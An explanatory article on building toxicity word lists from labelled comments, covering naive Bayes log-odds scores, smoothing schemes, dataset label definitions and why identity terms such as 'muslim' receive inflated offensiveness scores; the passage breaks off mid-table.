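# Word-level toxicity lexicons built from classifier log-odds, and why they flag identity terms

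## Toxicity word lists and the ideas needed to build one

A toxicity lexicon is a list of words, each with a label or number for how offensive people consider it. Moderators use these lists to find abusive comments, and developers use them to clean training text for language models. People wrote some of the lists by hand and calculated others from comments that readers had already sorted into offensive and acceptable. To calculate a list, people count how often each word occurs in each group and give high scores to words that are relatively more common in the offensive group.

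The calculation sometimes gives a high score to a word with nothing offensive about it. de Gibert, Perez and colleagues (2018), in *Hate Speech Dataset from a White Supremacy Forum*, labelled 10,568 sentences from Stormfront, a white nationalist forum, and scored each word by how much more strongly it went with hateful sentences than with the others. Zero on their scale means no lean either way. "Homosexual" came out at 5.05, level with "apes". "German" and "french" were among the least hateful words, and "white power" was among the least hateful two-word phrases. Nobody had passed judgement on any of these words. Members of the forum simply used "homosexual" at a much higher rate in hateful sentences than elsewhere, and a count cannot separate a word from the company it keeps. (Seven of the fifteen top words tie at exactly 5.05, so each probably rests on only a handful of occurrences.)

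An identity term is a word, such as "homosexual", that names a group by religion, disability, sexuality, ethnicity, gender or the like. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) drew up a list of 51 identity terms by hand. In *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020) picked 25 from the words to which a simple hate speech classifier gave the most weight. A false positive is an acceptable word or comment that a lexicon or classifier flags as offensive. Dixon and colleagues give the example of "I am a gay man", which early classifiers trained on Wikipedia comments rated as highly toxic.

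### Toxic, offensive, profane and hateful

Scores computed from labels depend on what the labellers were told to mark, and those instructions vary widely. One widely used dataset consists of comments from the discussion pages behind Wikipedia articles. Dixon and colleagues report that its labellers marked a comment as toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and "likely to make you leave a discussion", so the label depends on the comment's effect on other people in the conversation. Perspective, a comment-scoring service that Google is shutting down, uses nearly the same definition, according to Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*, and has separate scores for insults, profanity, identity attacks and threats.

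OLID, the Offensive Language Identification Dataset, contains 14,100 tweets and uses a different definition. *Predicting the Type and Target of Offensive Posts in Social Media* (Zampieri, Malmasi and colleagues, 2019) counts a tweet as offensive if it contains an insult, a threat or any profanity, even if it isn't aimed at anyone. One of its examples is a tweet in capitals about the worst experience of the writer's life, with a swear word for emphasis. Such a tweet seems unlikely to make anyone leave a Wikipedia discussion. Untargeted swearing makes up 551 of the 4,640 offensive tweets, about 12%, so a lexicon built from OLID will rate swear words as offensive partly because the labelling rule counts all profanity as offensive.

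Profanity depends only on which words are used. Google Cloud's *Moderate text* describes it as obscene or vulgar language and has a separate category for toxic content. Text can easily be profane without being toxic. Pamungkas, Basile and Patti point out in *Do You Really Want to Hurt Me?* that people often swear casually, sometimes to friendly effect.

Hate speech targets a group, or a person as a member of one. Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, asked crowd workers to label 24,802 tweets as hate speech, offensive but not hateful, or neither. The workers labelled 5% as hate speech and 76% as offensive. A racist attack counts as offensive in OLID, but in this dataset it belongs in the separate hate speech category. The workers tended to treat racist and homophobic words as hateful and sexist words as merely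 offensive, which would carry over into any word scores computed from their labels.

Definitions of hate speech differ in how they treat slurs. De Gibert and colleagues required a deliberate attack on a specific group, motivated by that group's identity. A sentence that used a homophobic slur for two men holding hands did not qualify by itself, because nothing in it was clearly an attack. *Explain the Flag* (Liartis, Kaldeli and colleagues, 2026) uses the United Nations' broader definition, which includes pejorative language about a group, and treats such a slur as derogatory even in a jibe between friends.

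Acceptable text needs a definition as well. *AfriHate* (2025), a collection of labelled tweets in African languages, defines neutral text as text without bad language, so a tweet that uses a swear word cheerfully does not count as neutral.

Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner (2020), in *Toxic, Hateful, Offensive or Abusive?*, compared six datasets and concluded that most were incompatible because their makers had used many different definitions for equivalent concepts. They also found inconsistent labels within a version of the Wikipedia comments released for a public competition. "Insult" and "obscene" are supposed to be subtypes of "toxic" in that dataset, yet 301 comments were labeled insult and 317 obscene without being labeled toxic. Pachinger, Hanbury and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Disambiguating the Definitions of Abusive, Offensive, Toxic, and Uncivil Comments*, read 23 papers and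 found that they nested the categories in contradictory ways. For example, Fortuna and colleagues treat toxicity as a kind of offensive speech, while a 2021 paper by Risch and colleagues treats offensive speech as a kind of toxicity. A word's score from one dataset is therefore a poor substitute for its score from another, even when both are called toxicity scores.

### Lists written by people and lists built from labels

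A curated lexicon is a list of terms that people write or select. Hatebase, probably the best-known one for hate speech, collected its terms from internet users and has since ended. *Getting Your Indices in a Row* (2025) describes a search of a language model's training data that used two other curated lexicons. One was LDNOOBW, a freely available list of obscene words. The other was Weaponized Words, which covers more than 137 languages and is open only to research teams that apply for it.

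People can read a curated list and see why a comment was flagged. *Addressing Hate Speech with Data Science* (2021) notes that such lists are easy to deploy and interpret, which matters when someone may be punished for a flagged comment and wants to contest the decision. People can also record information that word counts miss. Liartis and colleagues collected 11,310 English terms that Wiktionary labels as derogatory or similar, kept 3,904 of them, and described each term's harmless and offensive meanings. The Greek word for "sister", for instance, is also used as an insult to gay men. A language model did much of the filtering and wrote the descriptions, and two legal professionals checked a tenth of the English entries, so even a curated list can be partly automated. Human knowledge also helps with new slang. *New Terms, New Toxicity* (2026) presents 974 Chinese terms, many of which look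 innocent, gathered partly from websites where users explain internet slang to each other.

But curated lists also contain mistakes. Davidson and colleagues found "charlie" and "bird" in Hatebase, and *Evolving Hate Speech Online* (2025) reports that it also lists "India" as a slur. Every tweet that Davidson and colleagues had labelled contained a Hatebase term, so their 5% figure also shows how rarely a listed word signalled hate. De Gibert and colleagues found that Hatebase contained 9.28% of the words from hateful sentences in their Stormfront vocabulary and 6.57% of the words from the other sentences, a small difference. Coverage also varies by language. The multilingual lexicon that Lai-Lopez, Wang and colleagues (2025) used to mark words for rewriting in *ylmmcl at Multilingual Text Detoxification 2025* has 140,517 entries for Russian and 133 for Hindi.

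How much these faults matter depends on the job. Tufa, Markov and Vossen (2024), in *The Constant in HATE*, merged Hatebase with four other lists and flagged any Reddit comment that contained at least one listed word. On 1,505 comments labelled by native speakers, the merged list caught 53% of the toxic comments (its recall), while Perspective caught 8%. But only 17% of the comments the list flagged were toxic (its precision), against 35% for Perspective. It produced around 500 false positives while finding about 100 toxic comments. Tufa and colleagues accepted this because they wanted a wide first pass over the data, but it would be a serious problem for a moderator who deletes whatever the list flags. Even a clean list of slurs will miss sentences like one that Liartis and colleagues quote, which calls for a man's arrest on the grounds that he is a Muslim and so must be a terrorist.

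An induced lexicon is calculated from labelled text. Alavi, Nikvand and Shamsfard (2021), in *Offensive Language Detection with BERT-based Models, by Customizing Attention Probabilities*, built theirs this way because scoring words by hand is error-prone and can miss offensive ones. The method gives every word in the data a graded score, including misspellings and slang that nobody compiling a list had thought of, and researchers can rerun it when they get new labels. They can also use the lexicon to examine the dataset, since a strange score is a clue to what the dataset contains.

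Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and colleagues (2018), in *Inducing a Lexicon of Abusive Words*, took an approach between the two. They labelled a small list of words by hand and trained a program to extend it, using information about each word from large text collections and existing lexical resources. They report that a large set of labelled posts cannot supply this word-level information equally well, probably because each label applies to a whole post, so the harmless words in an abusive post get the same label as the abusive ones. This is a serious objection to inducing a lexicon from labelled posts.

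### Odds, logarithms and naive Bayes

The calculation begins by splitting each comment into tokens, the units that receive scores. A token is usually a word, but Alavi and colleagues used the tokenizer of the language model BERT, which breaks some words into pieces. Each comment also belongs to a class, here offensive or acceptable, and the base rate is the share of comments in the offensive class. It can also be computed over tokens. *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse* (2020) counts 15,362 toxic and 144,324 normal comments in the Wikipedia data, a base rate of 9.6%. In OLID it is 33%. Neither figure is a fair estimate of how rude people are online, because the Wikipedia collection includes extra comments from blocked users, and for OLID, Zampieri and colleagues searched Twitter for keywords likely to bring up offensive tweets, with a target of about 30%.

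The odds of something are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is not. For a randomly chosen Wikipedia comment, the odds of toxicity are 15,362 to 144,324, or roughly 1 to 9.4. Odds are useful because they can be updated for new evidence by multiplication.

Suppose it rains one day in five in some town. Before looking outside, a resident should put the odds of rain at 1 to 4. Then she sees dark clouds, which she has noticed on 80% of rainy mornings and 20% of dry ones. Because they are four times as common on rainy mornings, she multiplies her odds by four, which gives 1 to 1, or a probability of 50%. Next her neighbour leaves the house with an umbrella, which he does on 60% of rainy days and 10% of dry ones. She multiplies her odds by six, which gives 6 to 1, or a probability of 6/7 (about 86%).

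A naive Bayes classifier treats a comment in the same way, with tokens as the clues:

odds that the comment is offensive = base-rate odds × (ratio for token 1) × (ratio for token 2) × …

Each ratio is the token's rate in offensive text divided by its rate in acceptable text. The classifier is called "naive" because it assumes that, within each class, the presence of one token doesn't change the probability of another. This is like assuming that on rainy mornings the neighbour decides whether to carry his umbrella without looking at the sky, when he probably does look. Suppose he carries it exactly when the clouds are dark. The umbrella then has the same 80% and 20% rates as the clouds, so the naive method multiplies the odds by four a second time and gets 4 to 1, or 80%. The right answer is still 50%, because the umbrella adds no information beyond what the clouds already gave.

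Words in a sentence constantly overlap like this. "York" tends to follow "New", and the words of a stock insult appear together, so naive Bayes counts the same evidence more than once and its probabilities tend to be too extreme. It also gives a token the same ratio in every comment, whether the writer is attacking a group or belongs to it. But the independence assumption makes a lexicon possible, because it gives each token one fixed ratio that depends only on counts and can be written in a list. A classifier that responds to combinations of words has no such single number for each word.

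Multiplying dozens of ratios is awkward, and logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. The natural logarithm of a number, written ln, is the power of e (about 2.718) that equals the number. The logarithm of 1 is 0, so a clue equally common in both classes adds nothing. Ratios above 1 have positive logarithms and ratios below 1 have negative ones. Equally strong evidence in opposite directions gets opposite values, so ln 4 is 1.39 and ln ¼ is −1.39. Adding the resident's −1.39 for the base rate, 1.39 for the clouds and 1.79 for the umbrella gives 1.79, which is the log-odds of rain.

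To get from log-odds back to a probability, one applies the sigmoid function:

S(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

For x = 1.79, e^(−x) is 1/6, and the function gives 1 / (1 + 1/6) = 6/7, the same 86% as before. It gives 0.12 at x = −2, 0.5 at x = 0 and 0.88 at x = 2. It approaches 0 and 1 without reaching either and flattens towards the ends, so increasing x from 4 to 6 raises the result only from 0.982 to 0.998. Alavi and colleagues apply this function to the logarithm of each token's ratio, leaving out the base rate. This gives each token a score between 0 and 1, such as 0.88 for "idiots" and 0.25 for "airport".

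## Computing a score for each word with naive Bayes

The recipe that Alavi and colleagues follow needs only labelled comments and some arithmetic:

1. Merge the labelled datasets and reduce their labels to two, offensive and acceptable.
2. Split every comment into tokens.
3. Count how often each token occurs in the offensive comments and in the acceptable ones.
4. Add a small amount to every count so that none is zero (statisticians call this smoothing).
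5. Turn the counts into rates, divide the offensive rate by the acceptable rate, and take the natural logarithm. This is the token's log-ratio.
6. Apply the sigmoid function to the log-ratio. This is the token's offensiveness score.

Graham (2002), in *A Plan for Spam*, scored the words in his e-mail in nearly the same way. People who built spam filters after him ran into several problems that toxicity lexicons share.

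### Merging datasets that disagree

Alavi and colleagues wanted English scores that covered several kinds of abuse, so they merged the training data of three datasets. They took 4,400 offensive and 8,840 acceptable tweets from OLID, using Zampieri and colleagues' training split. They took 3,783 hateful tweets and 5,217 others from HatEval, which Basile et al. (2019) made for a competition on detecting hate speech against immigrants and women. The third source was TRAC-1, a collection of Facebook posts and comments with three labels. *An Empirical Evaluation of Text Representation Schemes on Multilingual Social Web* (2019) lists its English training data as 5,052 non-aggressive, 4,240 covertly aggressive and 2,708 overtly aggressive posts. Alavi and colleagues print the last figure as 2,078, apparently with two digits swapped. They treated both kinds of aggression as offensive, so the merged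 data has 15,131 offensive posts (about 44%) and 19,109 acceptable ones.

The relabelling affects the scores. Covert aggression means satire and sarcasm, and *Hater-O-Genius Aggression Classification using Capsule Networks* (2021) gives an example with no swear words, in which the writer accuses someone of being happy about an innocent person's death while displaying a picture about prayer. After the merge, "irony", "happy" and "innocent" each get an extra count on the offensive side. Covertly aggressive posts make up 28% of the merged offensive class. HatEval causes the opposite problem. Its definition covers only hate speech against immigrants or women, so a tweet that swears at a football referee is acceptable in HatEval but offensive in OLID. Both mismatches pull the scores of swear words towards the middle.

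Merging also changes the scores of words that are typical of one dataset, because the share of offensive posts is 58% in TRAC-1, 42% in HatEval and 33% in OLID. TRAC-1 supplies 46% of the merged offensive posts but only 26% of the acceptable ones. Suppose a harmless word occurs only in TRAC-1, and equally often in its aggressive and non-aggressive posts. If posts are about equally long in all three datasets, the word is 1.74 times as common in the merged offensive text and scores 0.63. A harmless word found only in OLID would score 0.39. TRAC-1 contains a lot of mixed English and Hindi, so the words whose scores rise are probably ones that Indian users write more than others do. This may partly explain the high score that Alavi and colleagues mention for "#Pakistan". Computing the log-ratio separately within each dataset and then averaging would avoid the problem.

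For Persian they found no dataset, so they made one from 4,988 tweets, Instagram comments and customer reviews. They first labelled a text offensive if it contained a word from their list of common swear words, then corrected mistakes by hand. This is a bit circular, since word scores computed from these labels will partly reproduce the list. How much depends on how many labels they corrected. They report that the list alone gets a macro F1 of 0.67 against the final labels (F1 combines precision and recall, and macro F1 averages it over the two classes). Random guessing would get about 0.5, because the classes are almost the same size, so the hand corrections must have changed many labels. They nevertheless take the 0.67 as a sign that the list covers most of the offensive texts.

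### The formulas

Let N_yi be the number of times token i occurs in class y, N_y the total number of tokens in that class, and |V| the size of the vocabulary, meaning the number of different tokens. Alavi and colleagues compute the rate of a token in a class as

rate = (N_yi + 1) / (N_y + |V|)

The 1 is the smoothing. Adding 1 to the count of each of |V| tokens raises the total by |V|, which is why |V| appears in the denominator, and the rates still add up to 1. The score of a token x is then

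offensiveness score = S( log [ P(x|OFF) / P(x|NOT) ] )

where P(x|OFF) is the token's rate in offensive text, P(x|NOT) is its rate in acceptable text, and S is the sigmoid function.

This can be simplified. Write a for the offensive rate and b for the acceptable rate. Since e^(−ln(a/b)) equals b/a,

S(ln(a/b)) = 1 / (1 + b/a) = a / (a + b)

The logarithm and the exponential cancel, so the score is the token's rate in offensive text divided by the sum of its rates in offensive and non-offensive text. A token three times as common in offensive text scores 0.75, and one equally common in both scores 0.5, the neutral point. The logarithm must be natural for it to cancel with the exponential. With base-10 logarithms, a token ten times as common in offensive text would score 0.73 instead of the correct 0.91.

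The simplified form is also a probability. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an occurrence of x comes from offensive text is

P(OFF|x) = a·P(OFF) / ( a·P(OFF) + b·P(NOT) )

If offensive and acceptable text are equally common, P(OFF) and P(NOT) are both ½ and cancel, which leaves a/(a + b). In *A Statistical Approach to the Spam Problem*, Robinson interprets the same formula as the probability that an e-mail is spam "in a world where half the e-mails were spams". Real comment sections are not evenly split, so a probability for real comments has to include the actual base rate of offensive text.

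Although the logarithm cancels, it is useful because naive Bayes classifies a whole comment by adding up its tokens' log-ratios, and scores between 0 and 1 cannot be added in this way. Eisenstein (2016), in *Unsupervised Learning for Lexicon-Based Classification*, proves that classifying text by counting the words it shares with two opposed lists, such as positive and negative words, is naive Bayes with some extra assumptions. The main ones are that every listed word has an equally strong ratio and that every unlisted word has a ratio of exactly 1. Under these assumptions, longer documents should be easier to classify. They were harder in all four of his datasets, so at least one of the assumptions is wrong, and he considers equal strength the crucial one. Computed scores avoid that assumption because each word gets its own ratio.

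### A toy corpus

Suppose the toxic comments in a small collection contain 20,000 tokens, the non-toxic comments contain 360,000, and the vocabulary has 10,000 words. The denominators are then 30,000 and 370,000.

"Idiot" occurs 60 times in toxic comments and 18 times in the others. Its rates are 61/30,000 and 19/370,000, or about 20 and 0.5 per 10,000 tokens. The ratio is 39.6, the log-ratio is 3.68 and the score is 0.975.

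"Muslim" occurs 20 times in toxic comments and 90 times in non-toxic ones. Its rates are 21/30,000 and 91/370,000, so the ratio is 2.85 and the score is 0.74. The score is high, even though more than four in five occurrences are in non-toxic comments, because there is 18 times as much non-toxic text. A neutral word with 20 toxic occurrences would have about 360 non-toxic ones.

Without smoothing the two words would score 0.984 and 0.80, so adding one hardly matters for "idiot" and slightly lowers "muslim". Smoothing affects rare words much more. A word that occurs once, in a toxic comment, has rates of 2/30,000 and 1/370,000 and scores 0.96, almost as much as "idiot". A word that is in the vocabulary but never occurs has rates of 1/30,000 and 1/370,000 and scores 0.925. (This can happen when the vocabulary comes from somewhere else, as with BERT's tokenizer.) Even a word that occurs once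 in a non-toxic comment and never in a toxic one scores 0.86. A word with no toxic occurrences scores below 0.5 only if it has at least twelve non-toxic ones.

### Why add-one smoothing favours the smaller class

Adding one to every count is like adding 10,000 imaginary tokens to each class, one for every word in the vocabulary. In the toxic class these make up a third of the total, and in the non-toxic class less than 3%. Each word's share of the imaginary tokens is 1 in 10,000, so the smoothed rates are

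toxic: 2/3 × (real rate) + 1/3 × (1/10,000)

non-toxic: 36/37 × (real rate) + 1/37 × (1/10,000)

Smoothing pulls both rates towards 1 in 10,000, but it pulls the toxic rate much harder. This raises the score of a word rarer than 1 in 10,000, because its toxic rate rises more than its non-toxic rate, and lowers the score of a more common word. A neutral word keeps its score of 0.5 only if its real rate is exactly 1 in 10,000, which means 2 toxic and 36 non-toxic occurrences.

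Most words in a vocabulary are rarer than average, so most harmless words get scores that are too high. For example, a neutral word that occurs on average once per 100,000 tokens in both toxic and non-toxic text will most likely have counts of 0 and 3 in the toy corpus. Those counts give it a score of 0.76, above "muslim". A very common word can instead score too low. If "the" occurs 1,000 times in toxic text and 18,000 times in non-toxic text, exactly 5% of the tokens in each, its rates become 1,001/30,000 and 18,001/370,000, and it scores 0.41. A score of 0.6 could therefore belong to a common word used more in toxic comments or a rare word used more in non-toxic ones.

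Rennie, Shih and colleagues, in *Tackling the Poor Assumptions of Naive Bayes Text Classifiers* (2003), describe a bias in the opposite direction. Naive Bayes uses the logarithms of estimated rates. The logarithm of a noisy estimate is too low on average, because the logarithm falls faster below the true value than it rises above it. The smaller class has noisier estimates, so its weights tend to be too low. They illustrate this with two coins, one that lands heads 25% of the time and one that does so 20% of the time. Someone tosses the 25% coin once and the 20% coin twice, then guesses that the next heads comes from whichever coin had the higher share of heads. The guess is the 20% coin in 27% of cases and the 25% coin in 24%, with ties in the rest, so the coin with less data is chosen less often even though it is more likely to land heads. For rare words in the toy corpus, this effect is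 small compared with the effect of adding one.

Their remedy is to estimate each class's weights from all the text outside that class, which evens out the amounts of data. This helped a lot on a collection with 105 classes. But it makes no difference to a lexicon with two classes, because the text outside the offensive class is the acceptable class, so each word's score still comes from the same ratio of rates.

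Rennie and colleagues also found that naive Bayes with add-one smoothing classified only 58% of documents correctly on that 105-class collection. Other researchers had reported 85% after tuning the amount of smoothing, and Rennie and colleagues got similar results when they tuned it too. Adding exactly one is therefore a convention, and it sometimes works badly. But adding less isn't enough to correct the scores in the toy corpus. With 0.01 added, "the" returns to 0.50, but a word with no occurrences rises to 0.947, and a word that occurs once, in a toxic comment, rises to 0.999.

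### Smoothing in proportion to frequency

A better repair is to keep the imaginary tokens but give each word a share that matches how common it is overall:

rate = (N_yi + m·p_i) / (N_y + m)

Here p_i is the token's share of all tokens in both classes combined, and m is the number of imaginary tokens added to each class. The word "the" makes up 5% of all tokens, so with m at 10,000 as before, it gets 500 imaginary occurrences in each class. Its rates are then 1,500/30,000 and 18,500/370,000, which are both exactly 5%, so its score is 0.5. Any word with equal real rates in the two classes also scores 0.5, however rare or common it is, because the imaginary tokens contain it at the same rate as the real ones.

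*Analysis of the Use of Background Distribution for Naive Bayes Classifiers* (2017) tests a closely related method that mixes each class's rate with the word's overall rate in a fixed proportion. The mixing helped most when there was little labelled data. On 20 Newsgroups, a set of messages from 20 discussion groups, the value at which precision equals recall was 0.22 with 50 training documents, against 0.10 for ordinary naive Bayes. With 1,000 documents it was 0.54 against 0.43, and by then two of the other methods did better. The ordinary version used much lighter smoothing than adding one, so the gains don't measure how much harm add-one smoothing does. *Naive Bayes for text classification with unbalanced classes* (2006) also reports that adjusting the imaginary counts improves classification when one class is much larger than another.

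Proportional smoothing corrects the scores of neutral words but takes no account of how much evidence there is. A word that occurs once, in a toxic comment, scores 0.998. So does a word that occurs fifty times in toxic comments and nowhere else, because its imaginary occurrences grow in proportion to its real ones.

Robinson's formula for rare words does take account of it:

f = (s·x + n·p) / (s + n)

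In this formula, p is the unsmoothed score, n is the number of e-mails that contain the word, x is the score assumed for an unseen word, and s is the weight given to that assumption. Robinson suggests starting with x at 0.5 and s at 1. A word seen once, in spam, then scores (0.5 + 1)/2, or 0.75, and its score moves towards 1 only if the word keeps appearing in spam. He reports that using f instead of p made spam filtering more reliable in every test.

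The table compares the methods on the toy corpus, with token counts standing in for Robinson's e-mail counts.

| Word | Toxic | Non-toxic | No smoothing | Add one | Proportional | Robinson |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| idiot | 60 | 18 | 0.984 | 0.975 | 0.974 | 0.977 |
| muslim | 20 | 90 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| the | 1,000 | 18,000 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| seen once, toxic | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.998 | 0.75 |
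| seen once, non-toxic | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.86 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| never seen | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0.925 | undefined | 0.50 |

Robinson's formula looks best here, but it isn't perfect for lopsided data. With 18 times as much non-toxic text as toxic text, a neutral word will nearly always appear first in a non-toxic comment. That first appearance is therefore very weak evidence, and a score of 0.25 is too low.

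Graham handled rare words more crudely. He gave no score to words below a minimum count of about five, kept the other scores between 0.01 and 0.99, and assigned 0.4 to words he had never seen. The minimum count is probably the part most worth copying because, combined with proportional smoothing, it removes most words whose scores depend on one or two comments and keeps the neutral point at 0.5 for the others.

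None of these methods changes the score for "muslim" much. It stays between 0.74 and 0.80 in every column, because 110 occurrences are enough to show that people in this corpus use the word at a higher rate in toxic comments.

### Counting tokens or counting comments

The method counts every occurrence of a token as separate evidence, but people who use a word once in a text tend to use it again. Rennie and colleagues found that the chance of an average word occurring nine times in a real document was about 1 in 20,000, while the assumptions of naive Bayes put it at about 1 in 10^21.

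A single comment can therefore distort a score. Suppose "cheese" occurs in 2 toxic and 36 non-toxic comments in the toy corpus, and so scores 0.5. If someone then posts a toxic comment that repeats "cheese" 300 times, the word's toxic rate becomes 303/30,300, which is 100 times its non-toxic rate, and its score rises to 0.99.

The simplest protection is to count comments instead of occurrences. If all the other comments have 20 tokens each, there are 1,001 toxic comments, 3 of which contain "cheese", and 18,000 non-toxic ones, 36 of which do. The ratio is 1.5 and the score is 0.60. Robinson counted e-mails this way. Peters (2004), in the mailing-list message *Tackling the Poor Assumptions of Naive Bayes TextClassifiers*, wrote that the SpamBayes filter counted each word only once per message because that had worked better in tests. Eisenstein cites a similar result for film reviews and notes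 that a review of *The Joy Luck Club* may use "joy" and "luck" many times even if the reviewer hated the film.

Rennie and colleagues compromised by replacing each count f within a document with log(1 + f), so the 300 repetitions would count about 8 times as much as a single mention. The choice rarely matters for short comments, but Wikipedia discussions and forums have long ones, and counting the comments that contain a word takes no extra work. Counting comments does not solve the problem with unbalanced classes, however, and the smoothing still needs the same care.

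### TF-IDF weights

Alavi and colleagues first converted the counts to TF-IDF weights, although their formula defines N_yi as a number of occurrences. TF-IDF multiplies a token's count by the logarithm of the total number of comments divided by the number that contain the token, which gives rare tokens more weight relative to common ones. Rennie and colleagues explain that common words get less weight because such a word may by chance be slightly more frequent in one class, and it occurs so often that this small difference can sway many decisions.

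The benefit for a lexicon is less clear. Without smoothing, the multiplier cancels when one rate is divided by the other because it is the same in both classes. The class totals also change, but this only shifts every token's score by the same amount. With smoothing, TF-IDF makes the problem with rare words worse. The toy corpus has 19,000 comments, so a word found in only one of them gets a multiplier of ln 19,000, or 9.85. After adding one to each class's count, a single toxic occurrence gives 10.85 against 1, compared with 2 against 1 for plain counts.

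Many versions of TF-IDF also scale the weights in each comment so that their squares add up to 1, which keeps long comments from dominating. In a comment of 20 equally weighted tokens, each token then has a weight of 0.22, so the "+1" in the formula adds the equivalent of four or five occurrences. The "+1" can therefore smooth very lightly or very heavily, depending on the version of TF-IDF.

Rennie and colleagues found that this scaling helped their classifier most, followed by the logarithm of the counts, while the multiplier for rare words seemed less important. Kibriya, Frank and colleagues concluded that both TF-IDF and the scaling matter (*Multinomial naive Bayes for text categorization revisited*, 2005). But both groups were classifying whole documents, where errors in individual words can average out. Lexicon users often look at one word at a time, and they can check a score much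 more easily against plain counts than against transformed ones.

### Word pieces, emojis and negation

Whole words are a better unit than word pieces for a lexicon that people will read. Alavi and colleagues had to score word pieces too because they wanted to use the scores inside BERT. A piece's counts come from every word that contains it. If a tokenizer splits "bastard" and "custard" so that both end in the piece "tard", that piece gets one score based on both words. Pieces also add to the double counting that naive Bayes is prone to, since a slur split into two rare pieces would count twice.

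Cleaning the text also affects the counts. Before splitting the English posts, Alavi and colleagues replaced each emoji with a written description and broke hashtags into words. The score for "pig" may therefore reflect pig emojis as well as the written word.

Negation is harder to deal with. "You're not an idiot" adds to the count for "idiot" in the acceptable class, which lowers the word's score a little. But a lexicon still gives "idiot" the same score in that sentence as in an insult. Eisenstein lists negation among the basic weaknesses of classifying text with word lists. Graham considered scoring pairs of words instead. In his mail "offers" scored 0.96, and he expected "special offers" to score 0.99 and "approach offers", as in "this approach offers", to score 0.1 or less. Pairs would also allow "not idiots" and "you idiots" to have separate scores.

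But most pairs are rare, and there are many more pairs than words. Suppose using pairs raises the toy vocabulary to 100,000. With add-one smoothing, a very common neutral pair would then score only 0.18, because five-sixths of the toxic class would be imaginary tokens. Scoring pairs requires proportional smoothing and a lot of data.

### The scores that Alavi and colleagues print

Dividing a score by one minus the score turns it back into a ratio. The table shows this ratio for the English scores that Alavi and colleagues give. A ratio above 1 means the token is more common in offensive text.

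| Token | Score | Ratio of offensive to acceptable rate |
|---|---|---|
| idiots | 0.8843 | 7.6 |
| sucks | 0.8352 | 5.1 |
| filthy | 0.8316 | 4.9 |
| pig | 0.8044 | 4.1 |
| cows | 0.8043 | 4.1 |
| hardcore | 0.756 | 3.1 |
| stubborn | 0.6292 | 1.7 |
| devil | 0.6225 | 1.6 |
| disabilities | 0.4464 | 0.81 |
| airport | 0.2489 | 0.33 |

The ratios are easier to compare than the scores. "Idiots" and "pig" have similar scores, 0.88 and 0.80, but the ratio for "idiots" is nearly twice as high. The ordering is mostly sensible, and "cows" may rank high because people use it as an insult for women, a group HatEval covers. The score for "hardcore" is a mistake, and Alavi and colleagues found that it led their classifier to flag a tweet in which someone admiringly called a quotation "hardcore".

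They also say that some normal English words have high scores. They count 3,352 English tokens above 0.6, which corresponds to a ratio of 1.5, and 5,588 Persian tokens, which they consider more reliably offensive. They attribute the difference to the English data, which mixes several kinds of abuse. The method also misses some offensive words. A Persian word meaning roughly "weak woman", which they describe as hateful, scored about 0.53.

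"Disabilities" is harder to judge. Its score is below 0.5, so the word is slightly more common in acceptable text, and a moderator who flags everything above 0.5 would not flag it. The two classes are nearly the same size, so smoothing has probably not moved the neutral point far. Other reference points are possible. Graham, for example, doubled all the counts from his legitimate mail to reduce false positives. That halves every ratio, so a neutral word scores 0.33 and a cutoff of 0.5 flags only words at least twice as common in the bad class.

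"Airport" is another reference point, since few people would find it offensive. The ratio for "disabilities" is 2.4 times the ratio for "airport". Naive Bayes multiplies ratios, so replacing "airport" with "disabilities" in a sentence would make the estimated odds that the sentence is offensive 2.4 times as high.

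## Other ways to score words, and how to choose among them

A naive Bayes score has two weaknesses. One or two comments can give a rare word an extreme score, and a harmless word scores high if it often appears in abusive comments. Most alternatives address the first weakness, but only a few address the second, which is the one that matters for identity terms.

### The share of a word's messages that are toxic

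The simplest alternative is a fraction:

share = (toxic messages containing the word) / (all messages containing the word)

If each occurrence in the toy corpus is in a separate comment, "idiot" has a share of 60/78, or 0.77, "muslim" has 20/110, or 0.18, and "the" has 0.05. A neutral word's share equals the base rate, which is 5.3% here, so 0.18 for "muslim" is well above neutral. Shares put words in the same order as unsmoothed naive Bayes scores, because both depend on the ratio of the two rates. Shares are easier to interpret, because 0.77 for "idiot" means that if a moderator deleted every comment in the corpus that contained the word, 77% of the deletions would be correct.

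A word that occurs only once, in a toxic comment, has a share of 1, so people also require a minimum count. Karimi, Rossi and Prati (2021), in *UniParma at SemEval-2021 Task 5*, did this for a competition on finding the toxic parts of comments. Annotators had highlighted those parts, and a word's share was the fraction of its occurrences that they had highlighted. A minimum count of 40 and a minimum share of 0.7 left only ten words, including "stupid" (0.78) and "hypocrite" (0.88). This list got an F1 of 51.8 out of 100, and looser cutoffs of 20 and 0.4 raised that to 62.8. CharacterBERT, a neural model, got 65.1. Adding the ten-word list to its output raised that to 66.7, while adding the longer list raised it only to 65.9, probably because the longer list brought in more false positives.

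Highlighting helps keep harmless words from being scored as toxic, since a word next to an insult counts as toxic only if annotators highlighted it too. But annotators sometimes highlighted harmless words along with the insult. In one example from Karimi and colleagues, they highlighted "violent and aggressive immigrant".

Guragain, Estecha Garitagoitia and colleagues (2026), in *thaulab@EEUCA 2026*, used shares to help sort chat messages from the game World of Tanks into six classes. Two neural classifiers agreed on about 94% of messages. For the rest, a series of rules could change the result, and one rule used words that occurred at least five times and had a share of at least 0.80 in a serious class. A cutoff of 0.70 had caused false positives from ambiguous words such as "monkey", whose share in the hate and harassment class was 0.75.

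The cutoff of 0.80 is much stricter than it looks. Only 279 of the 42,959 training messages were hate and harassment, so a word has to be about 600 times as common in those messages as in the others to reach the cutoff. An offensiveness score of 0.80 requires a ratio of only 4. The minimum count of five is less strict, because a word whose true share is 0.5 has a 19% chance of reaching 0.80 in five messages but less than a 1% chance of reaching 0.7 in 40.

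Guragain and colleagues write that word scoring contributed most among their rules, but their results table doesn't quite support this. Macro F1 started at 0.6032, and the rules raised it in this order:

| Rule added | Macro F1 | Gain |
|---|---|---|
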